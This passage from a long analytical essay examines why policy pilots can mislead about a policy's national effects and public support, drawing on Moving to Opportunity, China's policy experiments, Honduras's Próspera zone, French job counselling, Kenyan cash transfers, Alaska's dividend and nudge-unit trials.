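A family that moved gladly might not want the programme as general policy, just as some basic income recipients doubted that everyone should get the money. A mother who turned the voucher down because her own mother lived downstairs might still be pleased that other families had the choice. HUD's summary of the final evaluation covers the families' housing, safety, friendships, health and income in great detail, but contains nothing about whether they thought the country should adopt the policy.

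### The people who lived where the families might move

The lottery included only families who wanted to leave public housing. Nobody asked the residents of the areas the families might move to, but some in the Baltimore suburbs objected. According to Shelterforce's *Neighborhood Choice* (1995), they were mainly working-class people who opposed housing subsidies in principle and feared large-scale racial and economic change. A common complaint, in the magazine's summary, was that others should not be subsidised to live in a neighbourhood that residents had worked hard to reach. History News Network's *Suburbs And The Poor* describes angry residents of Baltimore County shouting down an expansion of the programme in 1994.

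The dispute spread to several election campaigns. Many Republicans attacked the programme, although Jack Kemp, a Republican housing secretary, had embraced it. Shelterforce reports that Barbara Mikulski, a Democratic senator from Maryland, played a key part in moving the money for an extension to other uses. The critic Horowitz (1995), in *Pitfalls of housing redistribution*, puts the amount at $149.1 million for the 1995 financial year and says a joint House-Senate committee shelved it in late summer 1994. The original experiment went ahead in all five cities.

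According to Shroder, random assignment began only in late 1994, which means Congress dropped the extension before the experiment had produced any results. People outside the pilot effectively decided its political future, based on the views they already held of it.

Very few families arrived. In Baltimore, 146 families moved with the restricted voucher to 56 different areas, or 1.26 families for every 1,000 households there. HUD spread them out deliberately, because a new cluster of poverty would have defeated the programme's purpose. The original programme had $70 million for vouchers. If the extra $149.1 million had increased arrivals in the same areas proportionally, there would still have been only about 4 families per 1,000 households.

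Residents who expected large-scale change from this programme were therefore mistaken about its size. But some may have been worried about what would come next. If the policy succeeded, its supporters would presumably want to extend it to many more families, and neighbours could not learn what that would be like from a pilot designed to be almost invisible to them. The objection to the subsidy itself did not depend on how many families moved, so better information would probably not have removed it.

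It is hard to say how widely people shared these views. People who protest at public meetings also choose to take part, and they may be no more typical of the suburbs than the applicants were of the projects. Shelterforce, which was sympathetic to the programme, found no significant opposition in the other four cities. Residents there may have accepted the policy, but with one or two new families per 1,000 households, many could easily have been unaware of it. A survey of residents in the receiving areas, before and after families arrived, would have been a much better guide to their views than whether anyone protested.

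### When one family's result depends on another's

The neighbours' worry about numbers is related to a problem in the statistics. Sobel (2006), in *What do randomized studies of housing mobility demonstrate?*, pointed out that the usual estimates assume "no interference", meaning that a family's outcome depends only on its own draw in the lottery and not on which other families won. The assumption is doubtful when families know one another. A mother may settle better in a new area if her sister moves there too, and a family that loses the lottery may suffer when its closest friends leave the building.

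Interference can make a harmful policy look beneficial. Suppose, with invented figures, that every family in a housing project starts with a wellbeing score of 60. Half win vouchers and move, and their score falls to 57 because they miss their friends. The families left behind lose friends and helpful neighbours, and their score falls to 54. Researchers comparing the two groups would report that the vouchers raised wellbeing by 3 points, although everyone is worse off than before.

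Kling and colleagues argue that interference was probably small in the neighbourhoods families moved to, because they did not move in large clusters. But the figures for the four cities in Shroder's comparison imply that nearly 10 in every 100 families left the housing projects through the programme, counting both kinds of voucher, compared with arrivals of one or two per 1,000 households in the new neighbourhoods. Departures on that scale might have affected the people who remained, including the control group.

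When neighbours moved away, the families who stayed may have lost help with childcare, or they may have gained from emptier buildings and shorter queues for repairs. The published estimates of the vouchers' benefits are too high if these families lost out and too low if they gained. Such an effect is unlikely to explain the rise in young children's later earnings, because the departures would have had to do lasting damage to the young children left behind but not to the teenagers.

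A national programme would increase both kinds of interference, even before rents changed. Many more families would leave each project, and some neighbourhoods would have to take in more than one or two families for every thousand households. The families who never applied would then live in emptier projects, and suburban residents would notice their new neighbours. Both groups would have a say in whether the policy continued, but the Moving to Opportunity evaluation followed neither.

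## Where pilots are held: special economic zones and China's policy experiments

Moving to Opportunity's results would have looked quite different if it had run only in Los Angeles or only in Chicago. Place matters even more when a government tests rules for a whole economy. The government can't assign the rules to households by lottery, because they apply to everyone in the area, and it can pick an area where the rules are likely to work.

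A special economic zone is part of a country with different economic rules from the rest, usually lower taxes, simpler customs procedures and easier terms for foreign investors. Some zones are little more than an industrial estate with a tax break, while a few have their own regulations and courts. Supporters often treat a successful zone as a reason to extend its rules to the whole country. Some argue that people endorse a zone's rules by moving there. The best evidence on whether success in chosen places carries over to others comes from China, and events in Honduras show what can happen when people inside a zone and in the rest of the country disagree.

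### How China tried out market rules

China opened its first special economic zones in 1980, in Shenzhen and three other cities on the south coast. Shenzhen was across the border from Hong Kong, and foreign firms could invest there on terms that the planned economy did not allow elsewhere. The city also tried out rules that later became national law. In 1987 it auctioned the right to use a plot of state land, although the constitution did not yet provide for such sales. China amended the constitution the following year to permit them.

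The zones were part of a wider practice. Before adopting a major policy nationally, a Chinese ministry usually tries it in a few "experimentation points", which may be provinces, cities or counties. The ministry publishes guidelines, each local government writes a plan for carrying them out, and more places may join in later waves. The ministry then makes the policy national or quietly drops it. Wang and Yang (2021), in *Policy Experimentation in China*, trace the practice to the 1940s, when the Communist Party lacked the capacity to carry out land reform everywhere at once.

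The political scientist Sebastian Heilmann argued in 2008 that this practice, which he called "experimentation under hierarchy", could bring very large changes even in a rigid bureaucracy and against strong political opposition. Local officials try new methods, while leaders in Beijing protect them, decide which results to copy and stop the regions from drifting apart. Reformers therefore needed only permission to try something in one city, which left their opponents' institutions as they were, and did not have to persuade the whole party that markets were better than planning. By the time anyone proposed a national law, the reformers had results to show, and local officials and firms had an interest in keeping the new rules.

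Popper expected piecemeal reforms to win democratic approval first, but in Heilmann's account an experiment lets leaders go ahead without seeking the public's agreement beforehand. The public may come to endorse the policy later.

### Reconstructing 633 experiments

Wang and Yang (2025) report in *Policy Experimentation in China* that most experiments took place in favoured locations, and that local politicians made efforts that nobody repeated when the policy went national. They also find that the central government did not fully allow for this when it judged the results. The effect sizes that follow come from the study's 2021 working paper rather than this final version.

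Wang and Yang found the experiments by searching a database of Chinese government documents from 1980 to 2020 for the terms "experimentation points" and "experimental zones". The search produced 19,812 documents, 4,399 from central government and the rest from local governments. They grouped these by policy into 633 experiments, started by 98 central ministries and commissions. All but 39 tested policies that might later apply to the whole country. The average experiment lasted 2.25 years, and about 54 per cent led to a national policy.

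This method misses ideas that local governments tried and abandoned before Beijing took an interest. The 633 experiments therefore include only ideas that the central government thought fairly promising at the start.

### Richer places

For each experiment, Wang and Yang compared average income (GDP per person) in the chosen places with income in similar places that did not take part, using figures from the year before the experiment. They compared counties and cities only with others in the same province. They divided the gap between the two averages by its standard error, which measures how much the gap would vary by chance. About a quarter of the experiments had only one site, too few for this test, so they pooled each of these with four others.

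The chosen places were richer in 80.7 per cent of the experiments, compared with about half if ministries had chosen sites at random. In 50.5 per cent of the experiments, the gap was so large that random selection would produce one at least that size no more than about one time in ten.

Official guidance from the National Development and Reform Commission, which oversees many important experiments, was that the sites "should be fairly representative". But local leaders had a career incentive to take part. Taking part in a successful experiment was associated with a 22.3 per cent higher probability of promotion, while taking part in a failed one brought no such benefit. Cities joined more experiments when their leaders had better prospects of promotion.

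Personal connections also affected which provinces were chosen. When a new minister had once worked in a province, the ministry gave that province 28.8 per cent more experiments. Wang and Yang estimate that political motives of this kind account for nearly half of the bias towards richer places.

The bias was more common when local governments could volunteer, much as letting individuals opt in makes a pilot's participants less typical. The test found no clear bias in 61 per cent of the experiments where the central government assigned the sites, but in only 36 per cent of those that accepted volunteers.

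The bias towards rich places was slightly weaker for the most complicated experiments. It should have been strongest there if the reason for starting in rich places was that demanding policies need capable officials. The bias was also stronger for policies that the government was unsure about, where a fair test would have been most useful. Wang and Yang simulated a government that cared about getting good results during the experiment as well as about learning from it. Even when they gave learning no weight, the best design seldom favoured rich places much.

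Governments can avoid this bias. Wang and Yang cite other research that found little of it among the American states that pioneer new policies.

### Extra effort

Wang and Yang measured effort using county budgets, which they divided into six areas such as agriculture and infrastructure. Suppose a county joins an agricultural experiment and spends more on agriculture that year. It might be spending more on everything, or agriculture might be a national priority. They ruled out a general increase by comparing agriculture with the county's other spending, and a national trend by comparing it with agricultural spending in other counties. They also accounted for counties that always spend a lot on agriculture, and attributed any remaining increase to the experiment.

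Each additional experiment raised spending in the relevant area by about 5 per cent. The area's share of the county's budget rose by two or three tenths of a percentage point, from an average of 17.4 per cent. The increase was larger where leaders had better prospects of promotion. When the policies later went national, counties that had not been test sites showed no clear increase in spending on them.

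Five per cent is not much, but money is only part of the effort put into an experiment. A leader whose career depends on the result may also assign the best staff to the experiment and deal with problems personally. Wang and Yang compared the wording of local plans and found one indirect sign of this: leaders with better promotion prospects produced plans that were less like those of earlier sites, perhaps to attract attention.

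### Whether the government allowed for the bias

A government that knew its test sites were rich and unusually well run could discount their results. To find out whether China's government did this, Wang and Yang looked for lucky events that might improve an experiment's results without improving the policy.

Some counties earned large sums by converting farmland for building. How much they earned depended partly on how steep their land was and on national interest rates, which have nothing to do with the quality of an insurance scheme or a school reform. When a participating county's land revenue doubled for these reasons, the policy it was testing became 2.9 percentage points more likely to go national. When a new leader took over during the experiment with promotion prospects one standard deviation better than the old leader's, roughly a typical difference between leaders, the chance of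 national adoption rose by 7.1 points. Neither pattern should appear if the government fully allowed for luck when judging the experiments.

The policies also did much less for economic growth after they went national. Wang and Yang estimate that the average effect was 74 per cent smaller in places that had not been test sites. A policy that added one percentage point to growth in the experiment would add about a quarter of a point elsewhere. Places that resembled the test sites gained more. For each standard deviation by which a county's economy differed from those of the test sites, its growth was 0.6 to 0.7 percentage points lower, compared with average growth of about 8 per cent.

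Growth is a crude measure of success for many of these policies, which included education and health reforms, and it does not measure endorsement. But a government that expected a policy to bring the same benefits everywhere as in its pilot would usually have been disappointed, and so, presumably, would people who supported the policy for those benefits.

### A policy with winners and losers

The bias is worst when a policy helps the kind of place where the pilot is held and harms other places. Suppose a country has 100 districts of equal size, 30 rich and 70 poor. A new policy raises incomes by €40 a month per person in rich districts and lowers them by €30 in poor ones. After living under it, 70 per cent of people in rich districts and 35 per cent in poor ones want to keep it. The government tests the policy in eight rich districts and two poor ones.

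| Invented example | Rich districts | Average change in monthly income | Want to keep the policy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Pilot | 80% | +€26 | 63% |
| Whole country | 30% | −€9 | 45.5% |

The pilot finds a clear gain and a comfortable majority. The policy would nevertheless make the average person poorer and lose a national vote. The size of the error follows a simple rule:

error = (rich share of pilot − rich share of country) × (result in rich districts − result in poor districts)

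The error is 0.5 × €70, or €35, for income and 0.5 × 35 points, or 17.5 points, for support. The 17.5 points are the "where" term in the sum that converts participants' support into the electorate's. The error is zero if the pilot has the same mix of districts as the country, or if the policy affects rich and poor districts equally. An evaluator could correct it by reporting results for rich and poor districts separately and weighting them to match the country, but with only two poor districts, the correction would be imprecise.

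In a large experiment that began in 2003, China let provinces deal directly with counties on budgets and administration, without going through the cities in between. More than 1,100 counties eventually took part. Wang and Yang found that richer counties grew faster after joining, while poorer ones did worse. Extending the reform to every county would have had roughly no effect on average, with many winners and losers.

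In the first two years, the participating counties were much richer than the others. By 2007 the newly chosen ones were poorer. Poor counties that joined early also lost, so joining late does not alone explain the later results. China ended the experiment in 2015 without adopting the reform nationally. If the experiment had lasted about two years, as the average one does, the government would have seen mostly the counties that gained.

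### What the zones were for

Shenzhen's defenders can reply that the zone was meant to show that market rules could work at all under Communist rule, and to create a group of people who would defend those rules, not to be typical. Wang and Yang themselves distinguish the zones, which explored whole bundles of development policies, from tests of a particular policy. A favourable location is a sensible choice for showing that something is possible, and a policy that fails there will probably fail elsewhere too.

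Shenzhen did well by that standard, since some of its rules spread to the rest of the country. A zone can also test the kind of linked reforms that Alexander thought Popper had overlooked, because a city can change its rules on land, labour and investment together.

Creating a group of defenders is a more doubtful way to win endorsement. In the invented example, 70 per cent of people in the rich districts would want to keep a policy that most of the country would reject. A pilot there would give the policy well-connected supporters, who might get it adopted anyway.

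The Chinese government also tended to avoid places where people were likely to object. Wang and Yang found that cities with more protests in one year were less likely to host experiments in the next, especially when the central government chose the sites. Unexpected opposition was one reason ministries dropped experiments, but they were less likely to encounter it if they avoided cities with more protests.

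Shenzhen is also a poor guide to how zones usually turn out. UNCTAD, the United Nations trade and development body, counted nearly 5,400 zones in 147 economies in 2019, but advocates tend to mention the same few successes. In a study published that year, Susanne Frick, Andrés Rodríguez-Pose and Michael Wong used satellite data on night-time light to track economic activity in zones in 22 emerging economies. They found that zones had trouble sustaining growth and moving into more advanced industries.

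Night-time light is useful for measuring economic activity because many zones publish no reliable figures, but it cannot show whether a zone created new activity or drew it from nearby towns. Zones have no agreed success rate, partly because governments set them up for different purposes. Failures are also easy to overlook. Wang and Yang note that China explicitly cancelled few of its unsuccessful experiments.

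### Does moving in count as endorsement?

People and firms usually enter a zone by choice, which some supporters regard as better evidence of consent than a vote. This argument owes much to a 1956 paper by the American economist Charles Tiebout. To keep their taxes down, people can understate how much they value public services such as schools and parks, so a government may struggle to find out what they would pay for them. Tiebout suggested that households reveal their preferences by choosing between towns with different services and taxes, much as shoppers do by choosing between goods.

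Tiebout's model assumes that people know what each town offers, have many towns to choose from and can move freely. It also assumes that one town's policies do not affect its neighbours, and that people need not consider where the jobs are. The last assumption fits an economic zone badly, because jobs are usually the main thing a zone offers. Someone who moves to a zone for a much higher wage may dislike its labour laws and still find the move worthwhile.

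In the last part of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick used similar ideas in a moral argument. He argued that people differ too much for any one kind of society to be best for all of them. His utopia is therefore a framework in which people can set up different communities, join any that will accept them and leave if they are unhappy. A community may have strict rules that Nozick would not let a state impose, because its members have agreed to them. Communities that people dislike will lose members, so the framework works like a permanent system of pilots. Nozick accepted that real communities affect their neighbours, and that people may not know about the alternatives or be able to move easily.

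Nozick could count a community as a success even if most people didn't endorse it. If 1 per cent of a country loved a set of rules and 99 per cent hated them, a small zone with those rules could still fill up. A full zone is therefore weak evidence that the country would adopt its rules. Someone also has to decide that part of the country may have its own taxes and courts, and that decision affects people who will never live there.

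In a 1970 book, the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished between exit and voice. People who are unhappy with an organisation can leave it (exit) or try to change it by complaining, protesting or voting (voice). Moving into a zone is a form of exit from the country's ordinary rules. It shows that people expect to be better off inside, but not what they think the rules should be for everyone. They can express that opinion through voice, which is much closer to endorsement.

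Hirschman also noticed that exit can weaken voice. Nigeria's railways stayed bad despite competition from lorries, partly because the customers most likely to complain had switched to lorries. A zone could similarly attract the firms and professionals who would otherwise press for better courts and regulations throughout the country.

### Próspera

In 2011 the Honduran Congress approved largely self-governing regions based on the "charter cities" proposed by the American economist Paul Romer. Tercera Información's *Honduras* (2026), a highly critical account, reports that opponents collected signatures and filed more than 50 legal challenges. In October 2012 the Supreme Court ruled the law unconstitutional. That December, Congress removed four judges who had opposed the law. In January 2013 it amended the constitution to create a similar system, the Employment and Economic Development Zones,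 known as ZEDEs from their Spanish initials. Congress passed a detailed law later that year.

Honduras registered the best-known zone, Próspera, on the Caribbean island of Roatán in December 2017. The company behind it offered low taxes and a legal system based on common law, and planned to make money by developing land and charging residents for government services. It had raised more than US$166 million, according to Honduras Próspera's *Claimants’ Memorial* (2025), a filing in its case against Honduras. Residents and businesses joined by choice, so Próspera came fairly close to one of Nozick's communities.

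Xiomara Castro won the Honduran presidency in late 2021 after campaigning to abolish the zones. In April 2022 Congress repealed the law that governed them, in what Reuters described as a unanimous vote. It also started to remove the zones from the constitution but never finished. Although the people who entered Próspera had agreed to its rules, the country's elected representatives voted to end the system that allowed those rules.

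The investors did not challenge the repeal in the Honduran courts, as Wolters Kluwer's *A Local Remedies Pitfall Avoided—for Now* explains. In December 2022 they began a case at the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID), a World Bank body that handles disputes between investors and governments. On 20 September 2024, the date given in an ICSID document, Honduras's Supreme Court declared the whole legal basis of the zones unconstitutional. The ruling applied retroactively, as if the zones had never been lawful.

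Honduras Próspera says that opposition to the zones never had popular support, and cites a 2022 poll in which only 3 per cent of Castro's voters named it as a main reason for their vote. But a voter could strongly oppose the zones and still care more about corruption or the cost of food. The company also quotes grateful local workers. They may well be sincere, but Campbell's warning about voluntary testimonials applies to their statements.

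Its complaint about the court deserves more weight. It says the Supreme Court had upheld the zones at least three times before, and accuses Castro's government of filling the court with allies before the 2024 ruling. But the zones' supporters had also interfered with the court when they removed the four judges in 2012. Neither the creation of the zones nor their abolition clearly shows what Hondurans wanted, and no government held a national referendum on either.

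People living nearby were also affected, though they had not agreed to anything. The company says that 40 per cent of Crawfish Rock, a neighbouring village, depends on Próspera, and that it has provided running water and English classes there. In *Próspera*, an editorial for a Honduran radio station, Pineda (2026) objects to plans to develop Garífuna land on the mainland without consulting the Garífuna, an Afro-Indigenous people. A villager with a job at Próspera and a Garífuna family worried about its land could easily disagree about the zone, and we could not learn either opinion from the number of people moving in.

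### The price of changing course

The investors first sought US$10.7 billion, according to Law360's *ICSID Tribunal Rejects Honduras’ Objection To Island City Investors’ $10B Claim* (2025). In their October 2025 filing, they instead ask Honduras to restore their rights and cover their losses so far, or to pay US$1.63 billion. They argue that Honduras had guaranteed the zone's rules for 50 years. In March 2026 the tribunal refused to consider Honduras's jurisdictional objections separately (ICSID, *Procedural Order No 6*, 2026), and the case continues.

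The guarantee makes Próspera a poor pilot in Jowell's sense. Investors want fixed rules because they cannot easily recover money spent on buildings if the rules change. But a country that has promised 50 years of stability cannot easily change course if the pilot goes badly or its people want something different. If the investors win their case, Honduras may have to pay a great deal for ending the arrangement.

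In Heilmann's account, an experiment also needs national leaders who continue to protect it. China's ruling party could do so for decades, but Honduran voters could replace their government every four years.

They did so again in the 2025 election. Nasry Asfura of the conservative National Party took office in January 2026. Proceso Digital's *Blindadas futuras inversiones, tras vigencia del retorno de Honduras al CIADI* (2026) reports that Honduras's return to ICSID, which it had left in 2024, took effect on 16 August. According to Pineda, the government signed an agreement with Próspera on 17 July recognising it as a go-between with foreign investors.

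Próspera is still operating, and in July it announced a partnership with a subsidiary of the German company Merck KGaA, according to La Prensa's *Próspera firma alianza con empresa alemana y anuncia proyectos de innovación* (2026). But its legal position is unsettled. *Investing in Honduras as a Foreigner 2026* (Cruz, 2026) describes the zones as "legally void". In September the office that represents the Honduran state in legal matters filed a complaint against two people linked to Próspera, and Próspera responded by asking for talks, according to El Heraldo's *Próspera propone diálogo con instituciones hondureñas tras denuncia de la PGR* (2026).

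Tercera Información calls the zones a central issue in both the 2021 and 2025 elections. If so, Castro's victory is no better evidence that Hondurans rejected the zones than Asfura's is that they later accepted them, and both elections were also about many other things. A survey that asked Hondurans separately whether Próspera should continue and whether the country should have more such zones would measure endorsement better than either election result or the number of people who have moved in.

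## What changes when everyone is covered

Even a pilot in typical places with typical participants can mislead, because some effects of a policy appear only when it covers most people. These scale effects include changes in prices, wages, taxes and competition for jobs. They can make a policy better or worse than it looked in the pilot, and so raise or lower support for it. Expansion often also changes who runs the policy, and people can easily mistake the effects of worse management for scale effects.

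### Two hundred job seekers, one hundred vacancies

Suppose a town has 200 job seekers and 100 vacancies. Without help, half the job seekers find work. Now suppose the council pays a counsellor to help ten of them, and seven of the ten get jobs. The other 190 share the remaining 93 jobs, so 49 per cent of them find work. An evaluator who compares the two groups will report that counselling raises the chance of finding a job by about 21 percentage points.

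But the town still has only 100 jobs. Five of the ten would have found work anyway, so counselling got them two extra jobs that would otherwise have gone to two of the other 190. If the council helps all 200, 100 of them find work, the same number as with no counselling.

A larger pilot might not expose the problem. In the table, people with counselling are always 1.43 times as likely to find work as people without it, just as the first ten were.

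| People helped | Helped people who find work | Others who find work | Apparent gain (points) | Jobs filled |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 70% | 49% | 21 | 100 |
| 100 | 59% | 41% | 18 | 100 |
| 180 | 52% | 36% | 16 | 100 |
| 200 | 50% | – | – | 100 |

When 180 people get a counsellor, they do hardly better than they would have with no programme. The evaluator still measures a gain of 16 points, because the 20 people without a counsellor now do so badly. To measure the programme's real effect, the evaluator would have to compare the town with a similar one that had no counsellors.

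The example assumes that employers never create jobs in response to better applicants, which is probably too pessimistic. *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?* (Crépon, Duflo and colleagues, 2012) sets out a model that allows for different responses. Let θ be the number of vacancies per unit of job-search effort. Someone without a counsellor finds a job at a rate f(θ), which rises with θ. Having a counsellor makes the search more productive and raises the rate to e × f(θ), where e is greater than 1.

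Counselling increases the total search effort. If employers open new vacancies in proportion, θ stays the same and nobody loses. If they open none, θ falls and counselling only changes who gets the existing jobs, as in the town. Crépon and colleagues expected something in between, because a firm with a fixed number of managers and machines gains less from each worker it adds. They also expected more displacement when jobs were scarce, since better searching raises total employment only a little if employers are not hiring.

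### The French experiment

The French Ministry of Labour gave Crépon and colleagues a chance to test this in 2007, when it hired private agencies to help unemployed graduates. The programme was for people under 30 with at least a two-year degree who had been unemployed or underemployed for at least six months. Each participant was supposed to meet a personal caseworker every week. Agencies received up to €2,100 per participant, most of it only if the participant found a job lasting at least six months and then stayed in work.

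The researchers divided 235 local job markets into groups of five similar areas. Within each group, they randomly chose which area would offer counselling to 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent of eligible graduates. They then drew lots among the graduates in each area. This let them compare people who missed out on counselling with similar people in places without the programme, which the evaluator in the imaginary town could not do.

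Among graduates who were not already working, those offered the programme were 2.5 percentage points more likely to have a long-term job after eight months than those in the same area who were not offered it. Researchers running an ordinary trial would have reported this difference as the programme's effect. But the graduates who were not offered it were 2.1 points less likely to have a long-term job than graduates in areas with no programme. Those offered the programme were therefore only 0.4 points more likely to have a long-term job than graduates in areas without it, a difference too small to distinguish from zero.

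Only 35 per cent of the people offered the programme enrolled, so many of the others faced stronger competition without getting any help. For every 1,000 participants, Crépon and colleagues estimate that 36 found a long-term job because of the programme. Alongside them were about 2,300 eligible graduates in the same areas who did not take part, of whom an estimated 48 missed out on a job because of it. Without accounting for displacement, the estimate would have been 57 jobs gained and none lost.

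The apparent net loss of 12 jobs could easily be due to chance, as the researchers say. Their estimate of displacement is less certain than their estimate of the gain, and it comes mainly from men, which they could not explain. But the true displacement may have been larger, because they had no data on older or less educated job seekers who might have lost jobs to the graduates. By 12 months, the programme's effect on employment had disappeared.

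The experiment did not show that displacement grew as the share of people with an offer rose, but it may have been unable to detect such an effect. Eligible graduates made up only 19 per cent of young job seekers on average, so raising the share with an offer from 25 to 75 per cent changed the position of fewer than one in ten of the people competing for jobs. Displacement appeared stronger in occupations where eligible graduates made up more of the competition. The French results are therefore good evidence that a trial can overstate a programme's benefits, but weaker evidence that the benefits shrink steadily as the programme expands.

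Displacement was worst where jobs were scarce. J-PAL, a research network that promotes randomised trials, reports that in the most competitive job markets, graduates who missed out on counselling were 7.7 percentage points less likely to have long-term work than graduates in areas without the programme. Participants' own gains were also larger in these markets. A ministry that piloted counselling where unemployment was highest, to help those most in need, could therefore get its best results in the places where they most overstated the benefit of covering everyone.

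The effect of displacement on support is harder to determine. Participants knew who had helped them, but none of the 48 graduates could have known that a rival with a counsellor had taken a job they would otherwise have got, so they had no reason to blame the programme. If the imaginary town gave everyone a counsellor, 100 people would still find work, and many of them would credit the counsellor, much as lone parents did in the British New Deal. The programme could therefore remain quite popular even if it no longer had any effect on employment.

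### When the neighbours gain too

Cash payments in rural Kenya had the opposite effect on people who missed out. In *General Equilibrium Effects of Cash Transfers*, Egger, Haushofer and colleagues (2022) studied 653 villages. The charity GiveDirectly, which one of the researchers co-founded, gave about $1,000 to each of more than 10,500 poor households there. Only households with thatched roofs qualified, which was about a third of them. The payment equalled three-quarters of a recipient household's annual spending. In the villages that received money, payments came to more than 15 per cent of the local economy during the 12 months when they peaked.

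The researchers randomly divided groups of neighbouring villages into high-payment and low-payment areas. They then randomly chose two-thirds of the villages in the high-payment areas, and one-third in the low-payment areas, to receive payments. This let them see what happened to people who weren't paid but lived near many people who were.

About a year and a half after the payments began, recipients were spending 13.4 per cent more than they would have without the payments, an increase of $339 a year in dollars adjusted for local prices. Households that had received nothing were spending about 13 per cent more, an increase of $335 a year. An evaluator who compared the two groups would have concluded that the payments barely affected spending, when they had raised it across the whole area.

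Non-recipients' extra income came largely from wages. Recipients spent their money in local businesses, which then paid more to their workers. Prices rose by 0.1 per cent on average, and by less than 1 per cent even when payments were at their highest. Egger and colleagues estimate that each dollar of aid raised local income by about $2.50.

They cautiously suggest that local businesses had time to spare. The average non-farm business had 1.9 customers an hour, and the typical shop or workshop had no staff besides the owner. A miller who spends much of the day waiting for people to bring grain can serve more of them without raising prices. This unused capacity helped because the cash brought businesses more customers. In France, high unemployment made displacement worse because the programme provided counselling, which gave some job seekers an advantage over others without giving employers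 a reason to hire.

So the scale term can be positive in the sum that converts participants' support into the electorate's. Someone who receives nothing from a cash programme but earns more because of it has a reason to support it, and a trial that paid a few scattered households could not produce that benefit. Higher spending does not guarantee support. A shopkeeper may not connect a good year with payments to poorer neighbours, and wealth inequality within villages rose slightly, which some people may have minded.

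The result also depends on where the money came from. GiveDirectly's donors lived outside the area, so no one there paid for the programme. If the Kenyan government paid every poor household in the country, it would have to tax or borrow, and the taxes would reduce spending somewhere. The payments were also less than 0.1 per cent of Kenya's economy, too little to affect interest rates or the exchange rate. Although the experiment covered a large enough area to show how a large inflow of money affects a region, it doesn't show the effects of a programme that a country funds itself.

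### A payment to a whole state

Alaska has a permanent policy that covers nearly everyone. Since 1982 the state has paid residents a yearly dividend from its oil wealth, whatever their income or work. Peck (2023), in *When Governments Send Money, Do People Still Work?*, puts it at around $2,000 a person, or an average of $3,900 a household.

Alaska introduced its dividend for everyone at once, so it had no control group. In *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers*, Jones and Marinescu (2022) used the synthetic control method, which combines data from other states to estimate what would have happened in Alaska without the dividend. They found no effect on employment, but the share of people working part-time was 1.8 percentage points (17 per cent) higher.

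In an earlier version of the paper (2019), Jones and Marinescu noted that economic theory and previous studies of payments to individuals suggest that people who receive cash will work less. They think Alaska's results could differ because residents spend the dividend, which creates jobs. Employment responded more positively in businesses that serve local customers, which fits this explanation. A trial with a few thousand recipients can show whether they choose to work less, but not whether their spending creates work for other people.

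Jones and Marinescu's result counts against the fear that a universal payment must reduce employment, which is one reason people give for opposing basic income. But Alaska's dividend is much smaller than most proposed basic incomes. The €1,346 a month proposed in Hamburg would have been several times as much. And because oil revenue funds the dividend, Alaskans did not have to accept a new tax to get it.

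Alaska has kept the dividend for more than 40 years, but the source of the money also limits what we can infer from this about endorsement. Abolishing the dividend would take a yearly payment from every household, including those that would gain from better schools or lower taxes in return. If a basic income were funded by taxes, net payers could save money by voting to end it.

### When someone else runs the policy

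The organisation running a pilot may do the job better than the one that would run the policy nationally. This happened in a mild form in the Chinese experiments, where local officials made an extra effort during the test. In Kenya, researchers compared two organisations directly.

*Experimental evidence on scaling up education reforms in Kenya* (Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues, 2018) examines a plan to hire extra primary school teachers on short contracts. These teachers were qualified but earned at most half as much as a new civil service teacher, and schools could replace those who performed badly. Earlier trials, mostly run by charities, had raised test scores at low cost.

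The researchers randomly divided 192 state schools from all eight provinces into three equal groups. In one group, the charity World Vision managed an extra teacher for each school. In another, the Ministry of Education did so under the same types of contract. The third group got no extra teachers from the trial.

When World Vision was in charge, pupils' scores rose by 0.18 standard deviations, enough to move an average pupil from the 50th to about the 57th percentile. When the government was in charge, the estimated gain was 0.02, effectively zero. These figures are adjusted for the government's schools happening to have higher scores at the start. Without that adjustment, the gains were 0.15 and 0.12, and the difference between them could easily be due to chance. Adjusting is reasonable, but the comparison is less secure because the result depends on it.

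The government's teachers waited longer for their pay and had fewer monitoring visits, but only the pay delays were linked to smaller gains in test scores. Politics may have mattered more. In October 2010, before the trial had produced results, the government hired 18,000 contract teachers nationwide. The national teachers' union demanded permanent jobs and union wages for them, and the government made them permanent in September 2011.

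The short contracts were supposed to motivate teachers to perform well so that they could keep their jobs. Once the union was fighting for permanent posts, teachers working for the government in the trial had less reason to believe that their jobs depended on performance. Those working for World Vision were less exposed to the dispute. Bold and colleagues found some support for this explanation in surveys of the teachers, but describe it as tentative.

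If they are right, the effects of delivery and scale are hard to separate completely. The government and the charity each ran the test in 64 schools, so the number of schools cannot explain the difference in results. But the union had little reason to organise against a small trial. The prospect of 18,000 new teachers provoked it, and its campaign appears to have weakened the policy even in the trial schools.

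This makes endorsement harder to predict. A union may stay silent about a pilot that doesn't threaten its members, and an official could mistake that silence for consent. Parents may also like the charity's version of a policy but reject the government's. Keeping the charity in charge would not have been practical in Kenya, where World Vision worked in only a small fraction of districts.

Better design might have helped. When the trial's teachers received the higher of two salaries and parents on the school committee were trained to oversee them, scores rose by 0.4 standard deviations across the two organisations. Few schools tried this combination, so the figure is uncertain. The government did not use the combination in the national programme.

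### Some of the drop was never real

Results can also shrink between a study and a national programme because the original figure was too high. The clearest evidence comes from nudges, which are small changes in how organisations present a choice, such as a reminder or a simpler letter. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) compares trials in academic journals with all the trials run by two of the largest "nudge units" in the United States, teams that test such changes for governments. The nudge units ran 126 trials covering 23 million people.

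The average nudge raised the share of people who did what it encouraged by 8.7 percentage points in trials published in academic journals and by 1.4 points in trials run by nudge units. DellaVigna and Linos estimate that about 70 per cent of the gap arises because journals are more likely to publish striking results, a problem that small samples make worse. If so, most of the gap is not evidence that nudges lose their power when governments use them on large populations.

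Suppose a reminder raises attendance at a health check from 26 to 28 per cent. In a trial with 500 people in each group, chance alone can easily move the result by 5 points either way, so an increase must be about 5.5 points to count as statistically significant. If journals publish only significant increases, every published estimate will be more than two and a half times the true effect, even if no one cheats.

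DellaVigna and Linos estimate that selective publication accounts for roughly 5 of the 7.3 points between the two averages. Most of the rest comes from differences between the nudges. For example, government teams more often send a letter, where academics might speak to people in person. So most of the gap is not an effect of scale.

Some people can predict results at scale quite well. In an earlier version of the paper (2020), DellaVigna and Linos report that most of the people they asked to forecast the nudge units' results overestimated the effects, but people who worked on nudges professionally were almost exactly right. The professionals may have done better because they had seen disappointing trials as well as successful ones.

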